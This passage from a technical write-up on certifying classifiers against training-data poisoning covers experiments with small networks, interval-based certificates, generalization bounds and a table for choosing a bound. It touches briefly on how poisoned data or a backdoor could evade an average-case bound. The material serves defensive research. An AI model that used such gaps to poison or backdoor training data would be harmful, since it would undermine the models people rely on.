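| Half-moons | 25 to 3,200 | One hidden layer of 16 units | 10 to 2,500 | 0.1 |
| MNIST, odd or even digit | 500 | One hidden layer of 4 to 32 units | 10 to 1,000 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, animal or not | 500 | One to five hidden layers of 16 units | 10 to 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Tweets, hate speech or not | 500 | One hidden layer of 16 units | 5 to 400 | 0.01 to 2.0 |

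An additional half-moons experiment used up to 10,000 examples. Computing the bounds for 500 examples, 100 steps and 100 values of $k$ took only 2 to 3.5 seconds.

The new bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than the analytical bound of Hardt and colleagues, and similar in size to bounds that use estimated constants. On the half-moons dataset, Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound with estimated constants was consistently lower than the true generalization gap, so it was not a valid bound.

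Part of the improvement comes from making very small updates during training. Most runs used a step size of 0.05 and a clipping value of 0.1, so no parameter could move by more than 0.005 per step, or by more than a total of 1 over 200 steps, whatever the data. Adding hidden layers loosened the bounds, because each layer outputs wider intervals than it receives. Longer training can loosen them too, and Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker warn that the bounds may become vacuous for deep models or long runs.

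In another experiment, they raised the learning rate past $2/\beta$, the threshold above which the convex theorem of Hardt and colleagues no longer holds. The box calculation has no such threshold. The threshold is 8 in the running example, but it can be much lower for networks. With the $\beta$ of about 1,692 that Kuzborskij and Lampert estimated for their MNIST network, it would be about 0.0012, far below the learning rate of 0.05 used in most of these tests. Even below the threshold, the theorem would not apply to a network with a hidden layer, because the loss is not convex.

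The experiments also leave two possible attacks uncovered. A certificate for a head covers only the 500 examples that trained it, and poison in the training data for ResNet-18 or the language model could affect the features. For MNIST, the network's inputs were the 50 leading principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. Computing these from untrusted images has the same flaw as feature scaling on untrusted data, and the box does not account for it.

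### Which result is the poisoning certificate

The box and the loss ranges derived from it form a poisoning certificate. They hold for any dataset within $k$ replacements of the observed one, wherever the examples came from. The average width of the loss range over clean test inputs bounds how much $k$ poisoned examples can raise the average loss. This average can hide a backdoor, because an attacker who controls the test input can choose a point with a large possible change in loss. On half-moons, the test point with the largest possible change was usually far from the data.

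The main theorems of Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, and the bounds in their plots, concern the expected generalization gap. To get from one dataset to the whole distribution, they consider the stability of every other dataset $S^*$, but give less weight to those that differ from $S$ in more examples:

$$B(S) = \sup_{S^*} \; \varepsilon(S^*)\,e^{-j/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $j$ is the number of examples in which $S^*$ differs from $S$, and $\varepsilon$ is a dataset-specific stability measure. Changing one example in $S$ can change $B(S)$ by a factor of at most $e^{1/\sqrt{n}}$, so its value on one random dataset is a good guide to its average. With 95% confidence, the expected gap is at most about 3.9 times $B(S)$. Like other generalization bounds, this one fails if an attacker chose some of the examples.

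Multiplying $B(S)$ by $k$ does not give a poisoning bound either, because a dataset that already contains poison may be less stable than the original. If $\varepsilon$ is the uniform measure $\bar{\varepsilon}$ and $n = 500$, the definition of $B(S)$ allows 50 replacements to change the loss by up to 183 times $B(S)$. A trainer worried about 50 poisoned examples should compute the box for $k = 50$ directly.

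### Choosing a bound for a given model

If a model's features are fixed and trusted, training a linear head is often the simplest way to get a small bound. With logistic regression on 500 examples, inputs rescaled to norm at most 1, and 100 full-batch steps of size 0.05, the convex bound on the drift is 0.02 per poisoned example. A prediction with a score of 0.5 on an input of norm 1 then withstands 24 replacements, almost 5% of the data. If a linear head isn't accurate enough, the trainer can add a hidden layer and compute the box.

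| Model and training | What to compute | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, smooth convex loss | Drift bound $2L\alpha Ek/B$ | Rescaled inputs and $\alpha \le 2/\beta$ |
| Linear model with strong weight decay | Drift bound $2Lk/(\gamma n)$ | Averaged iterates, if the bound must hold for every order |
| Support vector machine | Drift bound $2L\alpha Ek$ | Proximal steps or a rounded kink |
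| Small network, or a head with a hidden layer | Box for $k$ replacements | Clipping, few layers, short training, preferably full batches |
| Very wide network with one hidden layer | Drift bound $C \cdot 2\alpha LTk/n$ | Full batches, smooth activation, limits on inputs and labels |
| Network trained with clipped, noisy updates | Differential privacy guarantee for $k$ replacements | Secret noise, and many trained models to certify single predictions |
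| Deep network, many passes, no added noise | Paired runs and test attacks | These give only lower limits on the possible harm |
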